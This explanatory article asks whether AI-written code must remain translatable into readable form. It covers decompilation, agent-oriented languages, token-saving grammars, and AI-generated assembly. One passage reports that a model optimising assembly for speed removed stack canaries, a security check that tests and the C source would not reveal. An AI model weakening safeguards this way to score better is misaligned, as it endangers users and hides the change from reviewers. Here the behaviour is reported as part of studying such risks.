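# Whether AI-written code must stay translatable into human-readable form, and how such code is explained

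## Readable, translatable and explainable programs

A computer program is a set of instructions for a processor, the chip that carries out a computer's calculations. People usually write programs as source code, which is text in a programming language such as C or Python. A compiler then translates the source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that the processor executes. People who want to understand or change a program normally go back to its source code.

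AI systems now write much of the world's software, mostly as source code in the languages human programmers use. Some people expect them to stop using these languages. If they do, it becomes an open question whether their code must remain convertible, on request, into something a person can understand. A program can be readable, explainable or checked without having the other two properties.

### From source code to machine code and back

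Most programmers seldom look at the forms a program takes between source code and machine code. Compilers commonly translate source code into an intermediate representation first, and do much of their rearranging there. The manual of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, describes three versions of its intermediate representation: a data structure in memory, a compact file on disk, and a text that people can read. The compiler then turns the intermediate representation into assembly, which spells out the processor's instructions in short words, and an assembler turns the assembly into bytes. *Machine-Level Programming I* (McCamant, 2018), a set of university course slides, shows a statement that stores a value `t` at a chosen place in memory in three forms: `*dest = t;` in C, `movq %rax, (%rbx)` in assembly, and the three bytes 48 89 03 in machine code.

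The step from assembly to bytes is close to a one-for-one substitution, so a simple tool, the disassembler, can mostly reverse it. A decompiler goes further back and turns machine code into something like source code, usually a rough C-like text called pseudo-C. Security analysts run decompilers on malware, and engineers run them on old programs whose source code nobody kept. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) traces the earliest decompilers to the 1960s, when people built them to move programs from one type of computer to another.

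### Multiplying by 12

Here are two short functions in C. (A function is a piece of a program that takes an input and returns a result.)

```c
/* weekly pay, at 12 dollars an hour */
long pay(long hours)    { return hours * 12; }

/* age in months */
long months(long years) { return years * 12; }
```

Both functions compile to the same few instructions on x86-64, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors. McCamant gives the first two instructions below for a function that multiplies by 12. The last one ends the function.

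```
leaq (%rdi,%rdi,2), %rax     add the input to its double
salq $2, %rax                shift the result left by two places
ret                          return
```

`%rdi` and `%rax` are registers, small storage slots inside the processor. `%rdi` holds the input at the start, and `%rax` holds the answer at the end. Moving every digit of a decimal number one place to the left multiplies it by ten. In binary, each one-place shift multiplies the number by two, so a shift of two places multiplies it by four. For somebody who worked 40 hours, the processor adds 40 and 80 to get 120, and the shift makes that 480.

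The compiler avoids a multiplication instruction for speed. Godbolt (2025) explains in *Multiplying with a constant* that an addition typically takes one tick of the processor's clock and a multiplication three or four. The whole function is nine bytes of machine code (48 8d 04 7f 48 c1 e0 02 c3), and the number 12 does not appear in them.

A decompiler can recover the 12, since 4 × (x + 2x) = 12x. It would print something like `long f(long a) { return a * 12; }` for both functions, and this code is correct and runs. The nine bytes contain nothing about wages or ages, so no decompiler can recover that information from them.

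That loss matters when somebody has to change the program. If the wage goes up to 13 dollars, the 12 in `pay` has to change and the 12 in `months` has to stay. Anyone who can read the source code sees at once which is which. Someone with only the decompiled text has to look for clues elsewhere in the program, if there are any, such as where the input comes from or a label next to the result on the screen.

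The arithmetic can also be compiled in several ways. In one of LLVM's test files, the multiplication is still explicit in the intermediate representation, as `mul nsw i32 %x, 12`, which means roughly "multiply the 32-bit whole number x by 12". LLVM compiles this line to x86-64 code that does the two steps in the opposite order from McCamant's, with the shift first. With the relevant optimisation switched off, LLVM uses an ordinary multiply instruction instead. ARM processors, the kind in nearly all smartphones, have a different instruction set, and *ARM's barrel shifter tricks*, the next post in Godbolt's series, covers the same sort of multiplication on them. Machine code is specific to a processor family, and its details depend on the compiler and its settings.

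Different source texts can also compile to the same machine code. Wood (2019), in *x86 Basics*, shows a C function that computes its result in six named steps, and notes that the single expression `(x+y+z)*(x+4+48*y)` compiles to identical instructions. Godbolt tried to get faster code than the compiler would normally produce by writing a multiplication by 522 as the sum of three shifts (522 is 512 + 8 + 2). The compiler turned them back into one multiplication, which is faster on a modern processor. A decompiler given this machine code would show a multiplication that Godbolt never wrote. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of decompilation with language models, say the original source is hard to recover because of this many-to-one relation.

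### What compilation leaves out

A processor does not use variable names. It finds a value by its location, in a register or at a numbered address in memory, so it works the same way whether the programmer wrote `hours` or `h7`. Comments, the notes programmers leave for one another in source code, disappear even earlier. *DIRE* (2019), a paper on recovering variable names, points out that the compiler's parsing stage does not pass comments on.

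*Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) says that comments, names and types are known to help people understand a program, but that decompiler output typically lacks them. (A type records what sort of thing a value is, such as a whole number or a customer record.) Conventional decompilers use placeholders for the missing names and types. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) gives the examples of `uVar1` for a variable and `undefined4` for a type.

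An example from security work shows how losing variable names makes code harder to understand. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) examines a function from an attack program that sends a network packet built to trigger a memory error in the receiving machine. In the source code, one variable's name identifies it as the length of the packet's header. The decompiler names it `n`, a guess based on the library functions that use it, and names another variable `v29`. An analyst can tell from `n` that the variable is some kind of length, but has to work out which one, and the attack depends on those lengths.

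Some of this loss is a choice. A compiler can write debugging information alongside the machine code, including names, types and the positions of functions, and *DIRE* describes this information as a great help to a decompiler. Software companies often leave it out of what they release. When McCamant ran a disassembler on the Microsoft Word program file, the tool reported no symbols, meaning no names for the file's parts. Even debugging information does not preserve comments. According to Shimane and colleagues, decompilation can reasonably aim for a text that preserves the program's behaviour and as much of the source-level structure as the machine code allows.

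### Readable, translatable, explained, verified

A program is readable if a trained person can follow its text without a translating tool. Writing it in Python or C does not guarantee this. Merino, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2026), in *Towards Actionable Visualization*, argue that AI-written code is often readable, but not reliably, because its readability is a side effect of training on human examples. They think such code can work correctly and still have a structure that people cannot understand. Code can also be readable without having been verified. A payroll function that mistakenly multiplies hours by 21 instead of 12 is as easy to read as the correct one.

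A program is translatable on request if someone can turn it into a readable version when asked, even if the program itself is unreadable. WebAssembly, a format for programs that run inside web browsers, comes close to this by design. Programs arrive in the browser as binary files that people can't read directly. WebAssembly's official goals include a text format that people can edit and that converts to and from the binary, so that users can still view a page's code. However, the text stays close to machine instructions. Multiplying an input by 12, for example, takes three steps: fetch the input, fetch the number 12, and multiply. A WebAssembly program is therefore translatable, but it remains unexplained unless someone describes its purpose. It is also debatable whether a long list of such steps counts as readable, and a rule requiring translation would have to specify how much the translation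 must provide.

An explained program comes with an account of what it does or why. The account may be in ordinary language and need not be detailed enough to run. Microsoft Word, for example, is explained but not readable, because its help pages describe what the commands do but customers receive the program itself as machine code. McCamant adds that licence agreements often forbid customers to reverse engineer commercial software, and that the law on this varies from place to place. A program may therefore be technically translatable even though the people who want a translation have no right to make one.

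A program is verified when someone has checked its behaviour against a specification, which states what the program must do, separately from how it does it. Suppose the specification for the nine bytes above is "return twelve times the input". The first instruction computes x + 2x = 3x and the shift computes 4 × 3x = 12x, so the function meets the specification for every input whose result fits in the register. This proof is valid even if the reader has no idea what the function is for. Tests are a weaker check, because a tester who sees the right answer for 0, 1 and 40 can only infer that the other answers are right. Neither the proof nor the tests show whether 12 was the right number to ask for, and the function remains unreadable and unexplained even after it is verified.

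"Faithful" describes a translation or an explanation, and only indirectly the program. A translation is faithful if it behaves as the original program does on every input, and an explanation is faithful if everything in it is true of the program.

Suppose a language model receives the nine bytes and writes `long weekly_pay(long hours) { return hours * 12; }`, but the original function converted years to months. The translation is faithful because it returns the same number for every input, but its names are wrong. A name is in effect a short explanation inside the code, and running the code will not reveal a wrong one. If the model also adds a higher rate for hours above 40, as many real payroll programs do, the code is still readable and perhaps more convincing, but it is no longer faithful because it returns different numbers for inputs above 40.

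Kohli and colleagues describe this second kind of error as the characteristic danger of decompiling with language models. Conventional decompilers preserve the machine code's behavior well but produce output that is awkward to read, while language models write fluent code that may behave slightly differently from the original. Shimane and colleagues report that decompilation researchers have therefore recently shifted their focus from whether the output is readable to whether it is faithful and can be checked mechanically.

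### Three positions

There are three main answers to the question of what people should demand of code that AI systems write.

The strictest requirement is that code must always be readable. AI systems would keep writing in languages that trained people can follow, and the running program would come from the same text that people read. A program that needed a tool to make it legible would not qualify.

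A looser answer is that code can be unreadable as long as it can be translated on request. AI systems could then write code in whatever form suited them, and most of the time nobody would read it. When an auditor or engineer asked, someone would have to produce a readable version faithful to the program.

Under the last answer, code could be unreadable and have no translation, as long as people checked its behaviour by other means, such as tests or a proof that it meets its specification.

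## Why AI systems may stop writing code for people

If AI systems go on writing ordinary Python and C, a rule that code must be readable adds almost no burden, because the systems produce readable text anyway. The rule starts to be a burden once another form of code is easier to write or runs faster.

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a whole word or a few characters. Each token takes computing power, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so the cost of using a model to read and write code depends mostly on the number of tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's price for GPT-4o as $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Indentation, blank lines, brackets and long names all use tokens, and programmers include many of these to help other programmers.

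### Languages made for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, running commands and reading the results. At least three programming languages for agents came out in 2026. The most compact is ilo, by Daniel John Morris, which its documentation describes as a language written by AI agents, not humans. The table below takes a short function that the documentation gives in both Python and ilo, and matches the two versions piece by piece. In the actual ilo program, the four pieces are on one line, separated by semicolons.

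| ilo | Python | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `tot p:n q:n r:n>n` | `def total(price, quantity, rate):` | names the function and its inputs |
| `s=*p q` | `sub = price * quantity` | works out the subtotal |
| `t=*s r` | `tax = sub * rate` | works out the tax |
| `+s t` | `return sub + tax` | returns the sum of the two |

Both versions calculate the cost of an order with tax. For three items at 10 dollars each and a tax rate of 0.2, the subtotal is 30, the tax is 6 and the result is 36. In the ilo version, `p:n` declares a numeric input `p`, and `>n` means the result is also a number. Operators come before the values they apply to, so `*p q` means p times q.

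According to the project, the ilo version takes 10 tokens and 20 characters, against 30 tokens and 90 characters for Python. The full ilo line has 36 characters, so the token counts may also be wrong. Most of the saving comes from using short names and a single line, which Python also allows. For example, `def tot(p,q,r):s=p*q;t=s*r;return s+t` is 37 characters long, though the 36 characters of ilo also include the input types.

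Compactness is only one of ilo's aims. The language has a small vocabulary and is meant to offer one way of doing each thing. Its tools check types before a program runs and report mistakes as short codes such as ILO-T004, which saves the agent from reading long error messages. An early feature turns ilo programs into JavaScript, the main language of web pages, so ilo code is translatable in a sense. But the ilo version doesn't record that `p` was a price, so a converter can't recover that information.

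Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system project, released the programming language NanoLang in January 2026. The project describes its syntax as "optimized for both human readability and AI code generation" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *jordanhubbard/nanolang*). NanoLang programs must include tests, and each line is supposed to have only one possible meaning. The compiler translates programs into C as an intermediate step.

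Zero, from the web-hosting company Vercel, is closer to NanoLang than to ilo. A function in Zero must declare its effects, meaning anything it does besides return a result, and the compiler enforces the declaration. The compiler also reports errors as structured data with fixed codes and suggested repairs. Zero's designers choose explicitness over brevity, even if the code ends up longer than a person would have written it. This suits agents, and it also lets human reviewers see what a function can affect without reading all of it. Like ilo, Zero is an early version that its developers expect to change.

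Ronacher (2026), in *A Language For Agents*, argues generally for strictness over compactness. Many existing languages let programmers omit details such as the types of values because typing code was laborious. Typing now takes little effort, and in his experience missing types trouble both agents and human reviewers. Since agents produce so much code, understanding it has become more important, and he thinks people might want longer code if it leaves less room for doubt during a review. Ronacher draws on his own work with agents and offers no measurements. He also expects that no human will ever see some of the code agents write. For that code, the reviewer's convenience no longer matters, but he would still want users to get an explanation of what the program will do.

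### Removing the layout and putting it back

Saving tokens doesn't have to mean giving up the readable version. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *AI Coders Are Among Us*, proposed what they call an AI-oriented grammar, a set of rules for writing the same programs with fewer tokens. They built one for Python, called SimPy, along with a converter that works in both directions. Take these two lines of Python:

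```python
if late:
    fee = 12
```

SimPy replaces Python's keywords and layout with special markers, each of which counts as one token. With the markers written as capitals and spaces added around them, the SimPy version looks roughly like this:

```
IF late BEGIN fee=12 END
```

The conversion goes through a syntax tree, which is a record of how the parts of a program fit inside one another.

1. A parser reads the Python text and builds the tree. At the top is an "if" node. Beneath it are the condition, `late`, and the body, which contains one assignment of 12 to `fee`. The colon, the line break and the indentation are not in the tree, because their only job was to show the parser where the condition ended and where the body began and ended.
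2. The converter walks through the tree and writes each node according to SimPy's rules. Python spends five marks on the structure of this statement: the word `if`, the colon, the line break, the start of the indentation and the end of it. SimPy spends three.
3. To go back, a second parser reads the SimPy text. It builds the same tree, because the three markers show the same boundaries.
4. The converter writes the tree out by Python's rules, which puts the colon, the line break and the indentation back.

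Sun and colleagues prove that their changes always preserve the tree. They added, replaced or removed only fixed marks such as keywords and punctuation, and did not change the rules about which parts can go inside which. The proof begins with the smallest pieces of a program, where each keyword or symbol has exactly one counterpart. It then works outwards. If a condition and a body each keep their trees, so does the "if" statement that contains them, and so does whatever contains that statement. The paper shows this step only for the "if" statement and omits the other constructs for lack of space.

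The main risk is ambiguity, since a text with fewer marks might have two possible readings. If SimPy separated list items with spaces instead of commas, `['1', '2']` would become `['1' '2']`, but Python already joins two strings placed side by side. SimPy therefore has an extra marker for joining strings. No method can detect ambiguity in every possible grammar, but the standard tool that Sun and colleagues used to generate their parser found none in SimPy's. They also converted a large collection of Python files to SimPy and back, and the text was unchanged apart from spacing. The reference solutions to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, gave the same test results after the same round trip.

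SimPy leaves the names alone, so `late` and `fee` come back as they were, which they usually would not after compilation.

The savings are modest. Sun and colleagues tested the tokenizers of 14 models, the components that divide text into tokens, and found that SimPy used between 8.6% and 34.7% fewer tokens than Python. Savings were largest with the least efficient tokenizers, those of GPT-2 and CodeBERT. GPT-4's tokenizer needed the fewest tokens for Python, and SimPy reduced that number by 10.4%.

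Pan and colleagues kept the existing grammars and simply removed indentation, line breaks and spaces wherever this left the syntax tree unchanged. They then asked ten models to fill in missing passages of code. The models had 24.5% fewer tokens of code to read on average, and their scores hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3, for example, solved 79.1% of the problems with the layout and 80.0% without it. The reduction would be smaller in ordinary files. In samples of 100,000 files per language, removing the layout cut tokens by 14.7% in Java, 13.2% in C++ and C#, and only 4.0% in Python, because Python's indentation is part of its grammar.

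Getting models to write without layout was harder. Models that read code without layout still mostly wrote code with it, and their output was at most 2.9% shorter than the same code in the tidiest standard format. When explicitly told to leave out the layout, GPT-4o did so and cut its output by 27.2% in Java, C++ and C#. Gemini 1.5 also removed spaces that the grammar needs, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%. But after further training on just 50 Java examples, Gemini 1.5 wrote 35.9% fewer tokens with no significant loss of correctness. For human readers, Pan and colleagues built a tool that strips and restores the layout in an average of 76 milliseconds per sample, and they confirmed that the syntax trees matched across their whole test set.

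Two later proposals compress code further. *Token Sugar* (2025) replaces common code patterns with shorthand that a program can expand exactly back into the original. In its main example, a model writes 23 tokens instead of 40. *Reducing Token Usage of State-in-Context Agents using Minification* (2026) shrinks code before an agent repairs it, partly by deleting comments. No converter can recreate those comments from the shortened code, so people have to keep the original. When the researchers also reduced indentation, the model wrote patches that no longer fitted the original files, so they had to tell it to write its changes with the usual four spaces.

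The cost of tokens is therefore a weak reason to give up readable layout and punctuation, since software can restore both exactly and almost instantly. But once names and comments are removed, the compact text doesn't contain the information needed to restore them.

### Writing machine code directly

A more drastic step would be to skip source code. Elon Musk forecast in 2026 that AI systems would write binaries directly. The agent languages ilo, NanoLang and Zero, which came out the same year, keep source code, which the agent writes and a compiler translates. Two sets of experiments from 2025 show how well language models could write assembly, which is one mechanical step from a binary.

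In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave models short C programs and asked for assembly. The 20 test cases included matrix multiplication, image rotation and audio filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four main models, succeeding in about 28% of attempts for Intel-type processors, 35% for ARM and 32% for RISC-V, a newer and simpler instruction set. Most of the errors were obvious, such as nonexistent instructions, and the assembler rejected the code. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all four models date from 2024 and far stronger ones have followed. Even within the study, bigger models did better than smaller ones, and a model that reasoned before answering beat one that did not by five percentage points.

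In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave models C programs, each with the assembly that gcc, a standard compiler, produces for it at -O3, a high optimisation setting. The models had to write assembly that did the same thing faster. During training, a version that passed every test earned a reward equal to its speed relative to gcc's version, and any other version earned nothing.

The collection contains 8,072 programs with an average of 130 lines of assembly. Wei and colleagues kept 200 for the final evaluation and trained on the rest. On those 200, SuperCoder's code passed all the tests 95.0% of the time and ran 1.46 times as fast as gcc's on average. The average counts a failed or slower version as 1, since the user can always fall back on gcc's. Before training, the model's code passed 61.4% of the time and averaged 1.10 times gcc's speed. When SuperCoder wrote eight versions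 of each program and kept the fastest correct one, the average rose to 1.93.

A gain like that is a stronger incentive than a 10% saving on tokens, especially for programs that run constantly. But SuperCoder needs gcc's assembly to start from. When Wei and colleagues gave it only the C source, none of the code it produced compiled.

SuperCoder's method also leaves the C source in place, but a person reading it could miss a change that weakens security. Wei and colleagues sorted the changes that another model, Claude Opus 4, had made to the 200 evaluation programs into nine categories, one of which was the removal of stack canaries. A stack canary is a value that the compiler places in memory so that the program can detect a data overflow, which attackers often exploit, and stop. A program without one is slightly faster and still gives the right answers on ordinary inputs. The tests ran 96.2%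 of the lines in the evaluation programs, but they would reveal a missing canary only if they caused an overflow. Reading the C source would not reveal it either, because the canary does not appear there.

Writing machine code directly also conflicts with the goal of saving tokens. The one-line function that multiplies by 12 becomes three lines of assembly, and larger programs grow as well. Zhang and colleagues report that the assembly for ARM and RISC-V was sometimes so long that the models hit their length limit before finishing. To produce fast machine code, an AI system can write a short program and let a compiler translate it, then perhaps rework the few parts where speed matters most.

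### What models lose without familiar code

Language models learned to program from code that people wrote, and they do best with languages they have seen often, but an agent can partly make up for unfamiliarity by reading. Willison tested this with NanoLang just after its release. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 the project's guide for language models and asked for a program that draws a fractal, but the result did not compile. He then let Claude Code, an agent, look through the project's example programs, and it produced a working version. Ronacher reports that agents manage passably in Zig, a language that the models he has used know little about, if someone points them to the right documentation.

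Sun and colleagues tested what it takes to train a model to use a new grammar. They trained TinyLlama, a very small model, and measured the share of HumanEval problems it solved at the first attempt. It solved 10.00% after training on Python, 5.91% after training on SimPy alone, and 10.12% after training on Python followed by the full SimPy collection. When the SimPy stage used only a tenth of that collection, the score fell to 2.07%. Pythia, another small model, did somewhat better with SimPy alone than with Python alone. The full SimPy collection was simple to produce because a converter could make it from existing Python files. A language with no such converter would need another source of training examples.

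Names are harder to give up than punctuation. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in working programs and changed nothing else. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from its original code, which had names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. After the renaming, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

The same thing happened across a set of such programs. The score for GPT-4o's summaries of what the programs were for fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, with GPT-4o itself as the judge. DeepSeek V3's score fell the least of the four models tested, from 87.7 to 76.7. On solutions to programming contests, no model lost more than 5.6 points. Contest solutions already use mostly one- or two-letter names, and a reader can often recognise a standard algorithm from its structure, whereas the rules of Minesweeper or the difference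 between wages and months are much harder to see that way.

In most of the tests by Le, Pham and colleagues, renaming also lowered scores when models only had to work out what a program would output, a task in which names should make no difference. The steepest drop was for Llama 4 Maverick on the contest problems, from 80.2% to 56.4%, when the new names were strings of characters that are hard to tell apart. The researchers also gave the models new inputs with different correct answers. With the original names, Llama 4 Maverick gave the answer to the old input on nine contest problems, compared with five and three for two kinds of replacement names. Familiar names had evidently helped the model recall answers it had seen before, so some of the points lost after renaming had never reflected an understanding of the code.

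Removing descriptive names can even help a little. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested whether models could recognise known algorithms in code. With random names, the models missed 4 to 5 percentage points more of the algorithms but raised fewer false alarms. A method called `sort` can mislead a model that is looking for a specific sorting algorithm.

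A comparison with people supports the same conclusion. An earlier study asked 50 computer science students to predict the exact output of short functions. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the same tasks to seven small language models. Some versions of the functions had meaningless names and some had misleading ones. In others, a tool had cut the function into pieces and added code to choose which piece runs next, which hides the original order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and the two best models. The other five models got fewer than a quarter right on every version.

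| Reader | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names | Hidden order | Hidden order and meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |

Meaningless names hardly affected the two models' scores, while misleading names lowered them by 11 to 12 points. The students' scores dropped by only about two points with misleading names.

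An AI system that has to repair its own code a year later will usually need to know what the code is for, and these experiments suggest that, like a person, it would find this harder to work out without meaningful names. This is a reason to keep such names even in code that no human reads. The evidence is limited, though, because all of these models are small or more than a year old. The researchers also removed the names from code written for people, and a model trained from the start on code without meaningful names might cope better. A system could also record the purpose of its code in a separate document, which people might or might not be able to read.

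### How readable AI-written code is now

For now, AI systems write code that is about as readable as human code. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, gave 2,735 programming tasks to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6. Of these tasks, 1,000 came from open-source projects and 1,735 from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. Each task had a human-written Python solution from before 2022, when few programmers used language models. A scoring program rated the readability of every solution.

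The AI versions scored higher than the human ones in 57% of comparisons on open-source tasks and 51% on LeetCode tasks. The difference is statistically significant but small, with an effect size of 0.104 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum.

The flaws were different, however. Ye and colleagues examined pairs of solutions by hand and noted what was wrong with the less readable one. Human code most often lacked comments or had an inconsistent style, while AI code was most often too complicated for its task. AI code also had more comments that merely repeated the code, a flaw the researchers noted 24 times in AI code and 3 times in human code. Some AI solutions used unfamiliar outside libraries without explanation. The AI code was the best of five models' answers to each task, so a typical answer may well be worse.

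The choice of scoring program matters too. On 360 snippets that people had rated, the scorer of Ye and colleagues agreed with the human verdict at most 77.5% of the time, which makes it a crude measure of such a small difference. It relies largely on features from earlier readability models, and Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, show that such models can be badly wrong. One example is a very short program that works out the day of the week and hides a table of numbers inside a string of characters. Five developers all gave it the lowest possible rating, but four established readability models ranked it as more readable than about three quarters or more of the 1,100 samples.

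Wang and Barr's readability scorer, published in October 2026, combines 11 measurements. Some are simple, such as the length of the longest line and the number of operators per line. Others use a small language model to measure how surprising each name or value is, given the code before it. Across six collections of human ratings, the scorer's average correlation with people's judgements was 0.631, where 1 is perfect agreement on the ranking. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much larger model that scored each sample directly, reached 0.537. In one case it flagged a cryptic name and several unexplained values in a snippet but gave it 18 points out of 20, although people had ranked the snippet among the least readable in its collection.

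A scorer like Wang and Barr's could track whether the readability of AI-written code changes, though they did not set out to measure that readability. They suggest using such scores to train models to write more readable code, which they expect to help agents as well as people. According to Ye and colleagues, current tests of AI-written code mainly check whether it works.

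## Limits on turning a program back into something people understand

Almost any binary can become C if nobody minds what the C looks like. *N64: Recompiled*, a tool for moving Nintendo 64 games to modern computers, takes a game's instructions one at a time and writes C that imitates each of them. An instruction that adds 32 to register 4, for example, becomes this line:

```c
ctx->r4 = ADD32(ctx->r4, 0X20);
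```

Here `ctx` is a record of what the console's registers would contain, and `0X20` is 32 written in base 16. The same method would turn the nine bytes that multiply by 12 into this:

```c
ctx->rax = ctx->rdi + 2 * ctx->rdi;
ctx->rax = ctx->rax << 2;
return;
```

These lines are valid C and do what the original does, but they are essentially assembly written in C syntax. Lewis used the tool on a snowboarding game and, in *Snowboard Kids 2 is Recompiled*, calls the resulting code "not pretty". When something broke, Lewis was unlikely to understand the bug until someone had properly decompiled that part of the game.

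The tool also has to be told in advance which bytes are instructions and where each function starts. Lewis's first attempt failed in 2024 because the decompilation that would supply this information was not far enough along. A programmer can avoid this problem with an even cruder translation, by writing a C program that simulates the whole processor and pasting in the original bytes as a table of numbers. The result compiles and runs correctly, but a reader learns nothing from it.

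A rule that only required code to be translatable into C would therefore be easy to satisfy, and an auditor would learn very little from the result. A useful rule would also require the translation to be faithful, because otherwise a fluent but false version would pass. It would have to limit the reader's effort too, because the line-by-line version is already faithful but can still be too hard to follow. For example, the rule could require that a competent outsider be able to answer a set list of questions about the program within a certain number of hours.

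Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old games look for C that compiles to exactly the original bytes. Lewis, whom Willison (2025) quotes in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, also wants the code to look like something a developer of the time could have written.

### What compiling discards

A compiler discards much of a program's structure, as well as its names, types and comments. Kohli and colleagues list several ways this happens. A compiler may copy the body of a short function into every place that uses it, so that the function no longer exists as a separate piece. If it did this with `pay`, the wage of 12 dollars could end up in many places. It may also write out the body of a loop several times in a row to save jumps, and delete code that can never run. A record with a customer's name, address and balance becomes a stretch of bytes with no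 marked boundaries between the fields.

Compilation can make even ordinary arithmetic hard to recognise. *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* (Engel, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a division by ten. The machine code multiplies the input by 429,496,730 and keeps only the upper 32 bits of the 64-bit product, which amounts to dividing the product by 4,294,967,296. The first number is about a tenth of the second, so an input of 40 gives 4.

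A decompiler that recognises the multiplication as a replacement for division by ten can print `x / 10`, which is far easier to read. But the multiplier is slightly more than a tenth, and the error grows with the input. For 1,073,741,829 the multiplication gives 107,374,183, one more than the correct whole-number quotient. The readable version matches the original code only if the input never gets that large, and the decompiler has to establish this from the rest of the program.

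Many source texts compile to the same binary, so a decompiler has to choose one, and even a good choice may differ from what the author wrote. If an AI system writes machine code directly, there may be no original source to recover. In that case, names such as `hours` never existed, and a translator would have to invent them.

### Telling instructions from data

The line-by-line translation assumed that someone had already found the instructions. This is difficult because a binary stores instructions and data as the same kind of bytes. On Intel-type processors, instructions also vary in length, so a disassembler that starts one byte too early can misread everything that follows. Engel, Verbeek and Ravindran (2024), in *On The Decidability Of Disassembling Binaries*, give an example with these six bytes:

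```
00 48 29 D8 FF E0

Starting at the first byte:
  00 48 29    add a number to a place in memory
  D8 FF       divide one decimal number by another
  E0 ...      the start of some further instruction

Starting at the second byte:
  48 29 D8    subtract register rbx from register rax
  FF E0       jump to the address in rax
```

In the example, the first byte is data and the program jumps over it, so the second reading is correct. A disassembler that follows the program's jumps will find that reading. But then it reaches the last instruction, a jump to the address in `rax`, and can continue only if it can work out what that address might be.

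No algorithm can turn every program back into something people understand. Suppose some bytes come straight after a loop. The processor will run them as instructions only if the loop ends, so a disassembler has to know whether it ends to classify the bytes. This is a case of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers it correctly for every program. If one did, a program could use it to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then do the opposite. Problems that no algorithm can solve in every case are called undecidable.

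Researchers had therefore generally described disassembly as undecidable. Yet a disassembler can decode an instruction at every address, whether or not the program reaches it. The result is full of overlapping instructions, but it contains all the real ones and runs correctly. Engel and colleagues conclude that both views are right under different definitions of disassembly. They proved five theorems, each for a different use of the assembly text, and checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies every step.

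| Use of the assembly text | What the disassembler must be told |
|---|---|
| Running and debugging the program | Nothing |
| Verifying that it is safe | A list that includes every address it can reach |
| Tracing the paths it can take | Where each computed jump can lead |
| Changing single instructions in place | Nothing |
| Moving code around, or decompiling it | Where each computed jump can lead |

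All five theorems assume that the program does not rewrite its own instructions while running. The last two also assume that it never reads its instructions as data or jumps into the middle of an instruction. For decompilation, the program must also work the same way wherever it sits in memory.

A list of jump destinations has to be reasonably short to be useful. A tool could satisfy the definition by listing every address as a possible destination of every jump, but nobody could follow the program with such a list. Finding a precise list from the binary alone is hard. *Analyzing Bytes* (Priyadarshan, Jiang and Sekar, 2026) still describes disassembly and identifying functions as major challenges on x86 processors.

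The compiler has most of the missing facts when it builds the program. Engel and colleagues (2026) had a compiler record where the instructions are, which numbers are addresses, where jumps can lead, and how memory divides into separate objects. They used this data to disassemble 198 test programs, then reassembled them and ran the tests again. All but one passed, and the failure came from a rare arrangement of data that their disassembler did not yet support. The saved data made files 27% larger, compared with 158% for ordinary debugging information. It did not slow the programs down, but compiling took 57% longer.

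The saved data makes disassembly reliable, but it does not make the program much more readable. It omits names so that companies can sell software without revealing their source code. According to Engel and colleagues, someone could turn the disassembled code into C, but it would lack proper types and use `goto`, an instruction to jump to another line, for every choice and loop. Recovering types, ordinary loops and expressions such as `x / 10` remains about as hard as it was without the saved data.

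The method also relies on a compiler and generally does not work for handwritten assembly. An AI system that wrote machine code directly would have to record the same facts itself.

### Rice's theorem

Even with a perfect translation, there is no general method for answering some questions about a program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Examples include "returns twelve times its input" and "never sends a password over the network". The theorem does not apply to properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word `if`, which a tool can easily check.

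The proof shows that a perfect checker for any such property would also solve the halting problem. Suppose somebody had a checker that could say, for every program, whether it returns twelve times its input. To find out whether some program P stops, they could write this function:

```c
long f(long x) {
    run_P();
    return x * 12;
}
```

If P stops, `f` goes on to the second line and returns twelve times its input; otherwise, `f` never returns. The checker's verdict on `f` would therefore show whether P stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

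The same construction works for any other non-trivial property of behaviour. If a program that runs forever lacks the property, the second line should be some program that has it, and vice versa. In both cases, the checker's answer depends on whether P stops.

The theorem strictly applies only to programs with unlimited memory. Real computers have limited memory, so every case could in principle be checked, but this is seldom practical. A function with a single 64-bit input has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

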